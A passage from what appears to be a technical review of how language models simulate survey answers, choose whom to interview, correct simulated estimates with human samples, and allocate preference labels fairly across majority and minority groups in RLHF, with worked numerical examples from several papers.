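The average weights each answer the person might give by the probability the model assigns to it. Suppose the model gives a resident a 50% chance of supporting car-free streets, so the entropy is 1 bit. It also gives the resident a 50% chance of driving to work, and predicts that 10% of drivers and 90% of non-drivers support the policy. Either answer to a question about driving would reduce the entropy to 0.47 bits, so the question has an expected gain of 0.53 bits. The resident's favorite season might be much harder to predict, but asking about it has an expected gain of zero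 if the answer is unrelated to support for car-free streets.

Wang and colleagues found that this approach beat random questions by more when predicting answers that less than 30% of the population gave than when predicting answers in general. This is encouraging for people with minority opinions, because a few well-chosen questions can reveal an unusual view that their traits would not.

### Choosing whom to ask

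Ding and colleagues extend the method to whole populations, where a pollster can afford to question only some of the people in each round. They combine a language model trained in Wang and colleagues' way with a graph network like GEMS. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model estimates the information gain from each remaining question for every person. The system adds up these gains and selects the question with the largest total.
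2. The graph network gives each person a vector. If the budget allows *k* interviews, the system sorts people into *k* clusters with similar vectors and picks the person at the center of each.
3. Those people answer the question. Their answers become new links in the graph, and the network predicts how everyone else would have answered.
4. The system adds both the real and the predicted answers to people's records and starts the next round.

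Adding up the gains favors questions that are useful for many people. In a population of 1,000, a question that gains 0.1 bits per person totals 100 bits. It would be chosen over one that gains 0.9 bits for each of 50 unusual people and nothing for the rest, which totals 45. The researchers prove that choosing the best question one round at a time comes within a constant factor of the best possible plan, but the proof assumes that no question's value is concentrated in a very small group. Everyone interviewed in a round gets the same question, whereas in Wang and colleagues' version a person who gave a surprising answer could get their own follow-up.

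Two people with identical traits have identical vectors until one of them answers a question, so clustering can't show in advance which of them is a dissenter. A person unlike anyone else may also be at the edge of a cluster, where the answer from its center predicts their views poorly. Even so, respondent selection helped high-sensitivity people the most on average.

### Results on three surveys

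The researchers tested the procedure on three American datasets:

- the 2024 Cooperative Election Study (CES), with 3,326 people and 30 questions on whether they support a policy
- OpinionQA, with 2,368 people and 30 questions from three polls
- Twin-2K, with 40 questions (the paper also gives 2,368 people for this one, although the panel has only about 2,000)

The researchers trained the system on people in the South and tested it on people in the West. The system had no answers from anyone in the West until it chose whom to question. In each trial, it could choose from 20 questions, and the researchers measured how well it predicted everyone's answers to five others that it never asked.

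The procedure beat the alternatives on all three datasets. On the CES, when up to 10% of people could be questioned per round, its accuracy was 17.1% higher than the best alternative's after one round and 12.6% higher after four. These are relative gains, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 56.3% would be a 12.6% gain. The advantage also held in the Midwest and with a much smaller language model.

Most of it seems to come from filling in missing answers, and less from choosing whom to ask. The table shows the percentage of target answers that the system predicted correctly after four rounds:

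| People asked | CES | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 76.0 | 46.7 |
| 30%, chosen at random | 78.4 | 48.0 |
| 30%, from cluster centers | 79.0 | 48.4 |
| 50%, chosen at random | 79.3 | 49.0 |
| 50%, from cluster centers | 80.1 | 49.6 |
| Everyone | 80.6 | 50.7 |

The graph network got 76% of the CES answers right without any interviews. Interviewing everyone raised this by only 4.6 points, and interviewing 30% of people achieved about two thirds of that gain. Choosing those people by cluster instead of at random added 0.6 points. These averages suit a pollster who wants to save money, but most of the people in them are easy to predict, so they can hide large errors for the rest.

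Ding and colleagues also tried filling in missing answers with the language model but without the graph. This did not reliably beat leaving the answers blank, and the model often became overconfident as the rounds went on, especially when few people had been interviewed. A likely reason is that the model predicted each person's answers separately, using information it already had about that person. Treating these guesses as real answers makes the model more confident without adding evidence, whereas the graph adds information from the latest answers of similar people.

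The graph's guesses also go into people's records as if they were real answers. If the network wrongly assigns someone their neighbors' view, later predictions about that person rely partly on the mistake. The tests may also make imputation look easier than it is, because the researchers left out anyone with missing traits or answers. People who skip questions are among those whose answers a pollster would most want to impute.

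### Correcting a simulated survey with human answers

Pollsters who only want a figure for the whole population don't need to predict each person correctly. They can simulate a large survey, ask the same question of a small random sample of people, and use the difference between the sample's real and simulated answers to correct the total. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested a standard version of this correction:

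estimate = λ × (average simulated answer in the large group) + average of (real answer − λ × simulated answer) in the small sample

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much to rely on the model. At 0, the estimate is simply the human average.

Suppose a model simulates 10,000 residents, and 70% of them support a policy. The city then asks 100 other residents, and 52 support it. The model had predicted that 66 of these 100 would support it, and 44 of those 66 did. It was right about 70 people (44 supporters and 26 non-supporters), but it overstated support by 14 points.

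| Method | Estimated support | 95% margin of error from chance | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation alone | 70% | ±0.9 points | – |
| Human sample alone (λ = 0) | 52% | ±9.8 points | 100 |
| Correction with λ = 0.4 | 53.6% | ±8.9 points | 120 |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 56% | ±10.4 points | 88 |

The simulation's estimate is probably the furthest from the truth even though its margin of error is by far the smallest, because that margin doesn't include the model's bias. With λ at 0.4, the correction makes the 100 interviews as informative as 120 would be without it. With λ at 1, the model's mistakes about individuals add more noise than its predictions remove, so the city would have gotten a better estimate from the interviews alone.

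Krsteski and colleagues tried this on a question about diet and two Pew questions, one on living standards and one on the Supreme Court. Without correction, the four simulation methods were off by 35% to 86% on average. Correcting them with 100 human answers and a λ calculated from those answers reduced the error to between 2.8% and 5.4%.

That is a large improvement, but most of it came from the human answers. The average λ was 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and only 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the correction gave the model's answers little weight. Compared with using the 100 people alone, adding the simulations was equivalent to surveying about 1 to 7 more people on average, and 14 in the best case. Fixing λ at 1 was equivalent to losing 32% to 43% of the sample on average.

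Human answers were also more useful for correction than for training. With 1,000 answers to divide between the two, the error was lowest when 200 went to training the model and 800 to correcting it. (They can't be the same answers, because a model will look more accurate than it is on the people it learned from.)

A correction calculated for the whole population can make the estimate for one group worse. Suppose a model predicts 60% support among both men and women, but the real figures are 40% for men and 60% for women. If the groups are the same size, the overall estimate is 10 points too high. Subtracting 10 points from each group's estimate improves the one for men but makes the one for women, which was correct, 10 points too low. Similarly, in the diet survey, the correction reduced the error from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but raised it from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The error fell for the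 other five groups tested.

The correction is least reliable for small groups. A group that makes up 5% of the population will have about five members in a random sample of 100, so the correction mostly reflects how the model misjudges everyone else. Correcting the group separately would be fairer, but an estimate based on five answers has a margin of error of around 44 percentage points. To get an accurate estimate for the group, a pollster has to interview more of its members.

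### How many respondents a model is worth

Without a new human sample, a pollster needs another way to judge how far to trust a simulation. Generating more answers doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate a more precise measure of the model's answers. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, work out how many simulated answers a pollster can use before the result becomes falsely precise.

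They start with a set of similar questions that people have already answered. For each question, they take *k* simulated answers and calculate a confidence interval, the range that should contain the true average. With a small *k*, the intervals are wide and usually include the human average. As *k* grows, they shrink around the model's average and begin to miss. The method picks the largest *k* before the misses become too common, then uses intervals of that size for new questions. (The researchers also widen all the intervals by a set factor and adjust *k* for this at the end.)

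Suppose 40% of people support a policy, but 60% of a model's simulated people do. For a random sample of *k* people, the usual margin of error around 60% is 1.96 × √(0.24/*k*), which exceeds the model's 20-point error only if *k* is 23 or less. On this question, the model is therefore about as accurate as a random sample of 23 people, which would also miss by up to 20 points. If the model were off by 10 points, it would match a sample of about 92.

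Huang and colleagues compare a model to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. A model worth 58 people behaves as if it contained 58 randomly chosen members of the population and passed each question to one of them. Asking it 10,000 times would show very precisely what those 58 people think, but nothing about anyone else.

On 385 OpinionQA questions, GPT-4o's simulated answers were about as informative as answers from 58 people, the highest figure among the eight models tested. For predicting whether students would answer math questions correctly, the figure was about 20 or fewer for all eight. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well score higher. The figures also depend on the type of interval used, and the researchers' proof covers only yes-or-no questions, while the OpinionQA test used average scores on a five-point scale.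 The figures are therefore better for comparing models than as exact numbers of people.

A model that Huang and colleagues' method rates as equivalent to 58 people won't turn a survey of 100 into one of 158. Krsteski and colleagues' correction removes the model's overall bias, so the model helps only if it can predict which people will give which answers. A model that gave the right percentages but assigned the answers to people at random would score very high on Huang and colleagues' method but would not improve the corrected estimate.

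Neither number shows how well a model represents a minority. Even 58 real people could easily include nobody who holds a rare view.

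## Which people are predicted badly, and how respondent sensitivity measures it

A system that predicts people's answers can be accurate on average but wrong about some people most of the time. To find those people, Ding and colleagues calculated each respondent's sensitivity.

### The definition and how the researchers estimate it

A respondent's sensitivity is

(accuracy when the system has seen all of the person's answers) − (accuracy when it has seen none of them)

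The system is not shown the answers it is trying to predict. When it is shown none of a person's other answers, it relies on the person's traits and on what it has learned from other people. Suppose a test has five questions, and the system predicts two of a resident's answers correctly without an interview and four correctly with one. The resident's sensitivity is 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.4. If the system got four right either way, the sensitivity would be 0, and if it got fewer right with the interview than without it, the sensitivity would be negative.

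Ding and colleagues estimate these scores in four steps:

1. They train a separate language model to predict people's answers.
2. They calculate its accuracy for each person with and without that person's answers.
3. They repeat this several times with different random choices and average the results.
4. They rank everyone by the difference and look at the top 50%, 30%, 10% and 5%. These tiers overlap, so people in the top 5% are also in the top 10%.

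The researchers give three intuitive explanations for high sensitivity: a person may be atypical, weakly connected or hard to predict with certainty. They didn't test how many people fit each explanation.

### How an average hides the gains

The table breaks down the system's accuracy after four rounds, in percent, by sensitivity. The "chosen" respondents are the ones from cluster centers.

| Survey and people asked | Everyone | Top 50% | Top 30% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
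|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Election survey (CES)** | | | | | |
| Nobody | 76.0 | 70.5 | 63.5 | 47.7 | 42.0 |
| Half, at random | 79.3 | 79.5 | 77.0 | 71.4 | 72.0 |
| Half, chosen | 80.1 | 81.2 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 82.6 |
| All | 80.6 | 84.2 | 84.4 | 86.1 | 90.9 |
| **OpinionQA** | | | | | |
| Nobody | 46.7 | 38.3 | 30.8 | 22.0 | 16.8 |
| Half, at random | 49.0 | 48.7 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 46.5 |
| Half, chosen | 49.6 | 49.6 | 48.5 | 52.2 | 52.9 |
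| All | 50.7 | 57.0 | 59.4 | 68.7 | 72.0 |

On the election survey, interviewing everyone instead of nobody raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points overall and by 48.9 points for the most sensitive 5%. In a population of 1,000, that is 46 more correct predictions per question, about 24 of them for the 50 most sensitive people. A pollster who saw only the overall figure might reasonably decide the interviews weren't worth the money.

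Choosing respondents carefully mainly helps predict the most sensitive people, which the average also obscures. With half the population interviewed on the election survey, choosing respondents carefully rather than at random raises accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 10.6 points for the most sensitive 5%. In the population of 1,000, that is 8 more correct predictions per question, about 5 of them for the 50 most sensitive people. The less sensitive half of the population gains nothing.

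This doesn't mean that the selection method is especially good at helping sensitive people, because they also have much more to gain. Ding and colleagues account for this with a measure called relative recovery:

(accuracy now − accuracy with nobody asked) / (accuracy with everyone asked − accuracy with nobody asked)

By this measure, choosing respondents instead of picking them at random closed an extra 17% of the gap for everyone on the election survey and an extra 22% for the most sensitive 5%. On OpinionQA, the figures were 15% for everyone and 12% for the most sensitive 5%. Relative to how badly the system had predicted them, choosing well helped sensitive people about as much as anyone else.

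### Why the tiers exaggerate sensitivity

Ding and colleagues put people in the top tiers if the gap between each person's two accuracy figures was large. Some of those gaps are large by chance, so the people in the top tiers look more sensitive as a group than they are.

For example, suppose interviews help everybody equally. The system has a 60% chance of predicting any answer correctly before an interview and a 70% chance afterward, so everyone's true sensitivity is 0.1. If each person's sensitivity is measured on five questions, and each prediction is right or wrong independently of the others, the 5% of people with the highest measured sensitivity will average 0.68. The system will seem to get 24% of their answers right before the interview and 92% afterward, even though these people are no different from anyone else.

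More questions reduce the problem, but even with 50 per person, the top 5% in this example would have an average measured sensitivity of about 0.30, three times the true value. Ding and colleagues used five target questions in each trial and averaged over several trials, but they had only 30 questions from each of these two surveys. The true distortion is hard to calculate, partly because a system that gets a question wrong before an interview is more likely to get it wrong afterward.

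The published results suggest that some people's answers may have misled the system. The top and bottom halves must average to the figure for everyone, so readers can calculate from the table how well the system predicted the less sensitive half. On the election survey, its accuracy for them fell from 81.5% with nobody asked to 77.0% with everyone asked. On OpinionQA, it fell from 55.1% to 44.4%. But chance would produce the same pattern, because ranking people by the gap also puts those whose predictions got worse by chance in the bottom half.

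Luck may also help explain why the system did worse than guessing for some people. The election survey's questions have two options, so guessing would be right half the time, but before any interviews the system was right about the top 5% only 42% of the time. This could be because these people consistently reject the usual views of those who share their traits, because the selection picked out the people the system got wrong most often by chance, or both.

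Researchers could largely fix this by ranking people on one set of questions and measuring the gains on another. Luck on the first set wouldn't affect results on the second, so any remaining gap between the tiers would reflect real differences. The paper's description of its method doesn't include such a split.

### What the measure leaves out

Sensitivity measures how much a person's answers improve predictions about that same person. Ding and colleagues also describe it as a measure of how informative a respondent is for later inference, which could instead mean how much the answers help predict other people. For example, if a resident has 200 neighbors who think as they do, the system can predict the resident from the neighbors' answers, so the resident's sensitivity is low. But if nobody on the street has been interviewed yet, the resident's answers would improve predictions for all 200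 neighbors. A resident who is unlike anyone else may have a sensitivity of 0.6 and reveal nothing about other people.

The researchers conclude that their method uses its limited interviews on the people who are hardest to predict, and that this improves inference about the whole group. But if the chosen half of the population included more sensitive people than a random half would, the gains in the top tiers, including the top 5%, could come simply from having those people's answers. The table combines people who were interviewed with people who weren't, so it can't show how much the interviews improved predictions about anyone else. Comparing accuracy only for people whom neither method interviewed would show that.

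A low sensitivity score doesn't mean that the system predicts someone well, either. If it gets two of five answers right both with and without an interview, the person's sensitivity is 0, the same as for someone whose answers it always gets right. On OpinionQA, the system got only 44.4% of the less sensitive half's answers right even when it had interviewed everyone. Many of these people were hard to predict both before and after an interview, although Ding and colleagues describe people with low sensitivity as well explained by their similarity to others.

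A pollster who interviewed people strictly in order of sensitivity would therefore neglect those whom the system predicts badly if interviewing them doesn't improve the predictions. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), a later paper by Ding, Gao and other colleagues, separately considers how poorly a person is represented and how much a question would help.

Finally, the measure counts only exact matches. Suppose a resident "strongly opposes" a policy and an interview changes the system's prediction from "strongly support" to "somewhat oppose". The prediction is much closer, but the resident's sensitivity doesn't change. This could matter for OpinionQA, where many questions have ordered answers, but not for the two-option questions in the election survey.

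### Who the sensitive people are

Ding and colleagues had data on eight traits for every respondent, including race, religion and party, but they don't report which traits were common among highly sensitive people. Their results therefore can't show that the system predicts any particular demographic minority badly.

Other studies do compare demographic groups and find fairly small differences. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, predicted answers from 68,846 people who took the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2021. Their system learns a list of numbers for each respondent from that person's other answers and combines it with a language model's representation of the question. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the system assigns a higher probability of agreement to a randomly chosen "agree" answer than to a randomly chosen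 "disagree" answer. Random guessing scores 0.5.

The overall AUC was 0.862 for predicting answers to a question in years when the survey hadn't asked it. It was 0.028 higher for people with a graduate degree than for people who hadn't finished high school, and 0.013 higher for people in the top income bracket than for those in the bottom one. The system also predicted White respondents better than racial minorities, and strong partisans better than Independents.

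These gaps are much smaller than those between Ding and colleagues' tiers. The comparison is rough, because AUC isn't the same as accuracy and the tiers exaggerate the differences between people. But we would expect small gaps between groups if hard-to-predict people were spread across all of them.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with "digital twins", language models told to answer as a particular person. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people on 164 new outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance.

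On average, the 500 answers barely improved accuracy. Peng and colleagues scored each prediction as 1 minus its distance from the real answer, with that distance measured as a fraction of the scale's width. The twins scored 0.748, a model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and one given no personal information scored 0.734. Random answers scored 0.629.

The extra answers were more useful for telling people apart. The average correlation between predicted and real answers rose from 0.145 with demographic facts alone to 0.197 with all the information. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen using the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their similar traits might predict 3 for both, while one given their earlier answers might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is one point off, but only the second pair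 shows which person feels less in control.

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which may partly explain why they were more accurate for moderates. A prediction near the middle of a scale can't be very far from a moderate's answer, but it can be far from the answer of someone at either end. Peng and colleagues didn't calculate sensitivity, so predictions may have improved a lot for a few people even though the average improvement was tiny, as happened on the election survey.

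### Disagreement and prediction error in 46 datasets

*Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do worse at predicting people who disagree with others. Perspectivist models try to predict how each person would rate a text, instead of a single correct rating. The study used 46 English datasets in which people had rated texts on things like how polite, hateful or funny they were.

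The researchers tested 15 algorithms, from simple averages to neural networks with a separate output for each rater. None used demographic traits. The researchers left out chatbots, which had cost too much and done no better in early tests.

A rater's disagreement score for a text is the share of other raters who gave it a different rating. If three of the four other people who rated a post chose a different rating from yours, your score for that post is 0.75. If one of four differed from you on another post, your score there is 0.25, and your average over the two posts is 0.5. The researchers also calculated sparsity, the share of a dataset's texts that a person didn't rate.

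They then estimated how these two traits were related to each algorithm's error for each person, using a regression:

error = (baseline for this algorithm on this dataset) + β₁ × disagreement + β₂ × sparsity + γ × (log of the number of test ratings) + noise

The error is the average squared difference between predicted and real ratings, divided by the square of the rating scale's width so that scales of different lengths are comparable. The baseline accounts for differences in dataset difficulty and algorithm quality, so the regression compares people within the same dataset whose ratings were predicted by the same algorithm. Disagreement and sparsity are measured in standard deviations from the dataset's average, so β₁ is the extra error for someone whose disagreement with others is one standard deviation above average.

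The analysis includes the number of test ratings because the researchers kept at least one rating from every person for training, so people who gave few ratings were less likely to appear in the test. The researchers also gave more weight to people with more test ratings, since their error figures are more reliable, and adjusted the weights so that a family of similar algorithms didn't count for more just because it had many members.

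| | Extra error per standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with other raters | 0.025 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Sparsity (fewer ratings given) | 0.001 | −0.001 to 0.003 |

On a yes-or-no dataset, if the algorithm predicts either yes or no, an increase of 0.025 means 2.5 more wrong predictions per hundred. On a scale from 1 to 5, the same increase adds 0.4 to the average squared error. An algorithm that typically missed an average rater by 1 point would miss someone whose disagreement is one standard deviation above average by about 1.18 points. This effect is modest, but it would be larger for the people who disagree most.

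To check whether a few datasets or algorithms were responsible for the result, the researchers repeated the analysis 10,000 times with random selections of the 16 dataset families, and six more times with a different family of algorithms left out each time. The link with disagreement held up well, even without the simple averages, which are bound to do badly on unusual raters. An earlier study of fewer datasets, *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (2024), also found that models of individual raters generally did better where raters agreed more.

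Some of this link is unavoidable. If everyone else rates a text 2 and one person rates it 4, any system that learns from the others will tend to predict 2. A good system would adjust its prediction if that person's earlier ratings were also unusual. Lowmanstone and colleagues' result shows that the algorithms they tested didn't adjust enough to remove the difference.

The disagreement score also has limits as a measure of minority opinion. It treats a rating of 1 as equally different from a 2 and a 5. It also can't distinguish someone with an unusual view from someone who clicks at random, so the researchers had to rely on the datasets' creators to remove careless raters.

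### Whether giving more answers helps

Lowmanstone and colleagues found no clear sign that predictions were worse for people who gave fewer ratings, contrary to their expectations. They suggest that someone worried about privacy could withhold ratings without getting much worse predictions.

This is compatible with the finding that some people's answers are very valuable. Ding and colleagues compared predictions about the same person with and without that person's answers. Lowmanstone and colleagues compared people who gave few ratings with different people who gave many, and everyone had at least one rating in the training data. People who rate thousands of texts may work faster or care less, which could cancel out the benefit of having more data about them. Lowmanstone and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone withholds ratings, which would require removing some of that person's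 ratings and retraining the algorithms.

Extra answers could also be useful mainly for a few people. On the election survey, answers from the most sensitive 5% of respondents greatly changed predictions about them, while the average for everyone barely changed. A regression that estimates one effect of sparsity for all raters would not show this.

### Disagreement and sensitivity compared

Disagreement and sensitivity will often pick out different people. The table shows what we would expect each measure to be for five kinds of respondent, if the system knows their traits and there are enough questions to cancel out luck:

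| Respondent | Disagreement | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Holds the usual view, as do most people with their traits | Low | Low |
| Holds a rare view that is common among people with their traits | High | Low |
| Holds the usual view, which most people with their traits reject | Low | High |
| Holds a rare view that fits their other answers but not their traits | High | High |
| Answers at random | High | Low |

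Lowmanstone and colleagues also guarded better against luck than Ding and colleagues. They calculated disagreement from the training data and error from separate test data, so bad luck in the test couldn't affect who counted as a dissenter. Their estimate is therefore more trustworthy than the size of the gaps between Ding and colleagues' tiers. But it is less useful for deciding what to do, because a pollster can't tell from a high disagreement score whether interviewing the person would help.

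### Rare preferences and inconsistent answers

Whether more interviews would help depends on why someone is hard to predict. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates how much people disagree with one another from how consistently each person answers. If someone gives the same answer 90% of the time and a model that treats everyone alike is right 60% of the time, better information about that person could raise accuracy by up to about 30 points. If they repeat their answer only 65% of the time, the gain could be about 5 points.

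Dong and colleagues count someone as a minority user if the majority's choice matches theirs less than half the time. By that standard, none of the five people who contributed the most ratings to a dataset of Reddit summaries were minority users, since the majority's choice matched theirs 81% to 87% of the time. Tests that use only the most active raters may therefore include nobody with consistently unusual preferences.

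Models also tend to be less confident when they predict a rating that differs from the majority's. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (2024) found this in a model that learns each rater's labels separately. The paper suggests that the unusual ratings may be mistakes, or that the model may be poor at learning them.

Simulated users can help separate these explanations because researchers can make them perfectly consistent. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, used a dataset called Personal-LLM, in which reward models play the part of users with different tastes. They tested several systems that learn which of two responses each user prefers. Accuracy rose with the share of other users who had similar preferences. The table gives the percentage of choices that each system predicted correctly on Personal-LLM and on DSP, a second dataset with common and uncommon preference styles:

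| System | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 57 | 88 | 31 | 79 |
| GPO (personalized) | 34 | 89 | 34 | 78 |
| P-RLHF (personalized) | 70 | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| PAFO (personalized) | 75 | 91 | 74 | 79 |

Inconsistent answers can't explain the gap on Personal-LLM, since each user's preferences stay the same. The standard reward model's 31% on DSP is well below chance, which suggests that it was predicting the majority's choice for people who preferred the opposite.

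Personalization doesn't guarantee better predictions for the minority. GPO did worse than the standard model for Personal-LLM's minority, even though it was designed to learn differences in preferences. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the training data, where common preferences appear more often and so have more influence on what the model learns.

PAFO reduces that influence by training a separate model for each preference group and then training a single model to match each group's own model. It requires information about who belongs to which group only during training. On DSP, it more than doubled the standard model's accuracy for the minority and left the majority's almost unchanged. At least some people with rare preferences can therefore be predicted from existing data, although real people are less consistent than simulated ones and may be harder to sort into groups.

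## Deciding whose feedback to collect and how much weight it gets

Developers rarely have enough human ratings for every person and question, so they often use a language model to predict the rest. These predictions are more accurate for some people than for others. If a developer can afford human ratings for only a fifth of the data, the choice of whose ratings to buy affects whose preferences the trained model gets right.

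In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding and colleagues study this choice using simulated people. One of their datasets has 77 people with African backgrounds, each with 612 pairs of chatbot responses to compare, or about 47,000 comparisons. A 20% budget covers labels for about 9,400 of them. For the other 37,700, a language model estimates from the person's profile which response they would prefer.

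### Three aims for a limited budget

Suppose a developer can buy one more batch of labels, all of which must come from one of three groups. The table shows how accurately the training data records each group's preferences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Share of population | Accuracy now | Members' gain from the batch | Gain in the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 80% | 0.85 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
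| M | 10% | 0.70 | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| T | 10% | 0.85 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

A developer who wants the best average will choose J, where a small gain reaches many people, while one who wants to help the worst-served group will choose M. A developer building a product mainly for group T might count its members' gains double, which raises T's figure from 0.005 to 0.010 and puts it first. For example, a company that makes a tutoring assistant might give extra weight to students who prefer guiding questions to short answers.

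### Training for the worst-served group

Researchers first applied the second aim to the training of the model itself. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proved that a single reward model fits a group worse the more distinctive its preferences are and the smaller its share of the raters. They also had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different preferences, and trained one reward model on both:

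| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Majority's choices predicted correctly | Minority's choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

With twice as many majority raters, the reward model was already no better than chance for the minority.

Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, has two stages. The first stage sorts raters into groups. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps. The second stage trains the language model. At each training step, it finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward.

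GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers with those of the model before this training, judging by each group's preferences. The new answers won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60% for the other. With a single reward model and a 10-to-1 ratio, they won 55% and 45%. But the max–min version seems to have learned from evenly split raters, so it is fairer to compare it with the single reward model at a 1-to-1 ratio, which won 56% and 52%. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) similarly prioritizes the worst-served group but trains the language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

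The max–min approach serves small minorities poorly, though they are the people it seems designed to help. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated one of the original experiments, in which most raters like positive film reviews and a minority likes short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before the method served it nearly as well as the majority. With less data, the minority's reward model had too few ratings to learn from, so training relied on a poor estimate of what the minority wanted. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead learns the features that matter to raters from everyone's data, and uses each group's own ratings only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. This raised win rates by up to 20%.

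The max–min objective has two other problems. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward in one group's model would leave its predictions unchanged but make the group look very well served. Max–min training therefore needs a way to put the groups' rewards on a common scale. It also ignores how well every group except the worst-off is served. If one group's average reward can't exceed 0.5, a model that gives that group 0.5 and another group 0.6 scores the same as one that gives them 0.5 and 0.9.

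Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid the second problem by comparing each group with what it could have had. They build on a measure called distortion from Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. For a given group,

distortion = (average utility from the best fixed mix of responses) / (average utility from the model)

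A distortion of 1.28 means that the best fixed mix would give the group 28% more utility than the model does.

The groups can overlap, as real groups do. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 groups could require over a million models, with hardly any data for most of them. Brodkey and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps one mix of responses for each group. For each user, it combines the mixes of all the groups the user belongs to, then updates those mixes based on the user's single choice between two responses. The amount of data it needs grows slowly with the number of groups but doubles when the smallest group's share halves.

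With enough users, the method guarantees every group a distortion of at most

(*b*/2) × (e^*b* + 1) / (e^*b* − 1)

where *b* measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. If people pick a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, *b* is 5 and the limit is about 2.5. Results can be much better than this worst case. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. The developer has to list the groups in advance, however, and the system has to know which ones each user belongs to.

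Another option is to protect people when the model chooses its response, without changing its training. *DARC* (2026) does this by scoring each candidate response on both its average rating and how much people disagree about it.

### How Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition chooses labels

Ding and colleagues' method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), changes which labels the developer buys, and it can express all three aims with one formula. It starts with each person's supervision utility, which measures how well the training data records their preferences:

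utility = 1 − (sum of expected squared errors on AI-labeled comparisons) / (number of comparisons)

If the AI gives a probability of 0.8 to the response the person would choose, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. Comparisons with a human label count as having no error. An AI that always answered 50–50 would give everyone a utility of 0.75, so the average utilities of about 0.82 at the start of the main experiments are only modestly better than that.

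The welfare of the whole population is

sum over people of *w* × (utility + ε)^ρ / ρ

The weight *w* sets how much a person counts, so a developer can give a target group larger weights. The curvature ρ, which is at most 1, sets how much extra priority goes to people with low utility. The shift ε is a small positive number that keeps the formula defined when utility is 0. (At ρ = 0, the formula uses a logarithm instead.)

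A small improvement in someone's utility adds about *w* × (utility + ε)^(ρ − 1) times that improvement to the total. Take two people with equal weights and utilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a shift of 0.5:

| | Person at 0.9 | Person at 0.6 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility plus shift | 1.4 | 1.1 | |
| Value of a small gain at ρ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of a small gain at ρ = −5 | 1.4^−6 = 0.133 | 1.1^−6 = 0.564 | 4.25 |

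At ρ = 1, the method maximizes the average regardless of who gains. At ρ = −5, the same improvement counts 4.25 times as much for the worse-served person. Even if the person at 0.9 belonged to a target group with double weight, the other person's gain would still count about twice as much. The ratio falls as the worse-served person catches up, reaching 1.56 at a utility of 0.8. Choosing the shift, ε, is also partly a choice about fairness, because a shift of 0.1 would make the original ratio 8.5 and a shift of 1 would make it 2.8.

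If ρ is negative enough, the best allocation raises the lowest utility as far as possible, whatever the weights. Ding and colleagues also prove that if the groups don't overlap and the budget is large enough to meet a minimum standard for each group, some set of weights will lead to an allocation that meets all of those standards.

The developer can't know the AI's errors before buying the labels, so WAPA estimates them using three larger models as stand-ins for the person. If the AI's probability is *p* and the three models' average is *q*, the expected squared error is

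*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The method then works as follows:

1. It calculates this error for every comparison.
2. It finds the comparison whose label would add most to total welfare, given the person's weight and current utility.
3. It adds that comparison to the list and raises the person's estimated utility.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the budget runs out, and only then does the developer collect the labels.

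Choosing labels one at a time gives the best possible list for the estimated errors, because each further label for the same person is worth no more than the one before. But the estimates can be wrong. If the AI gives 0.9 and the three models average 0.5, the expected error is 0.41, and the comparison is likely to make the list. If all three models also give 0.9, the expected error is only 0.09, but the real error is 0.81 if the person prefers the other response. Someone whose tastes differ from every model's predictions will therefore look well served and may get few questions.

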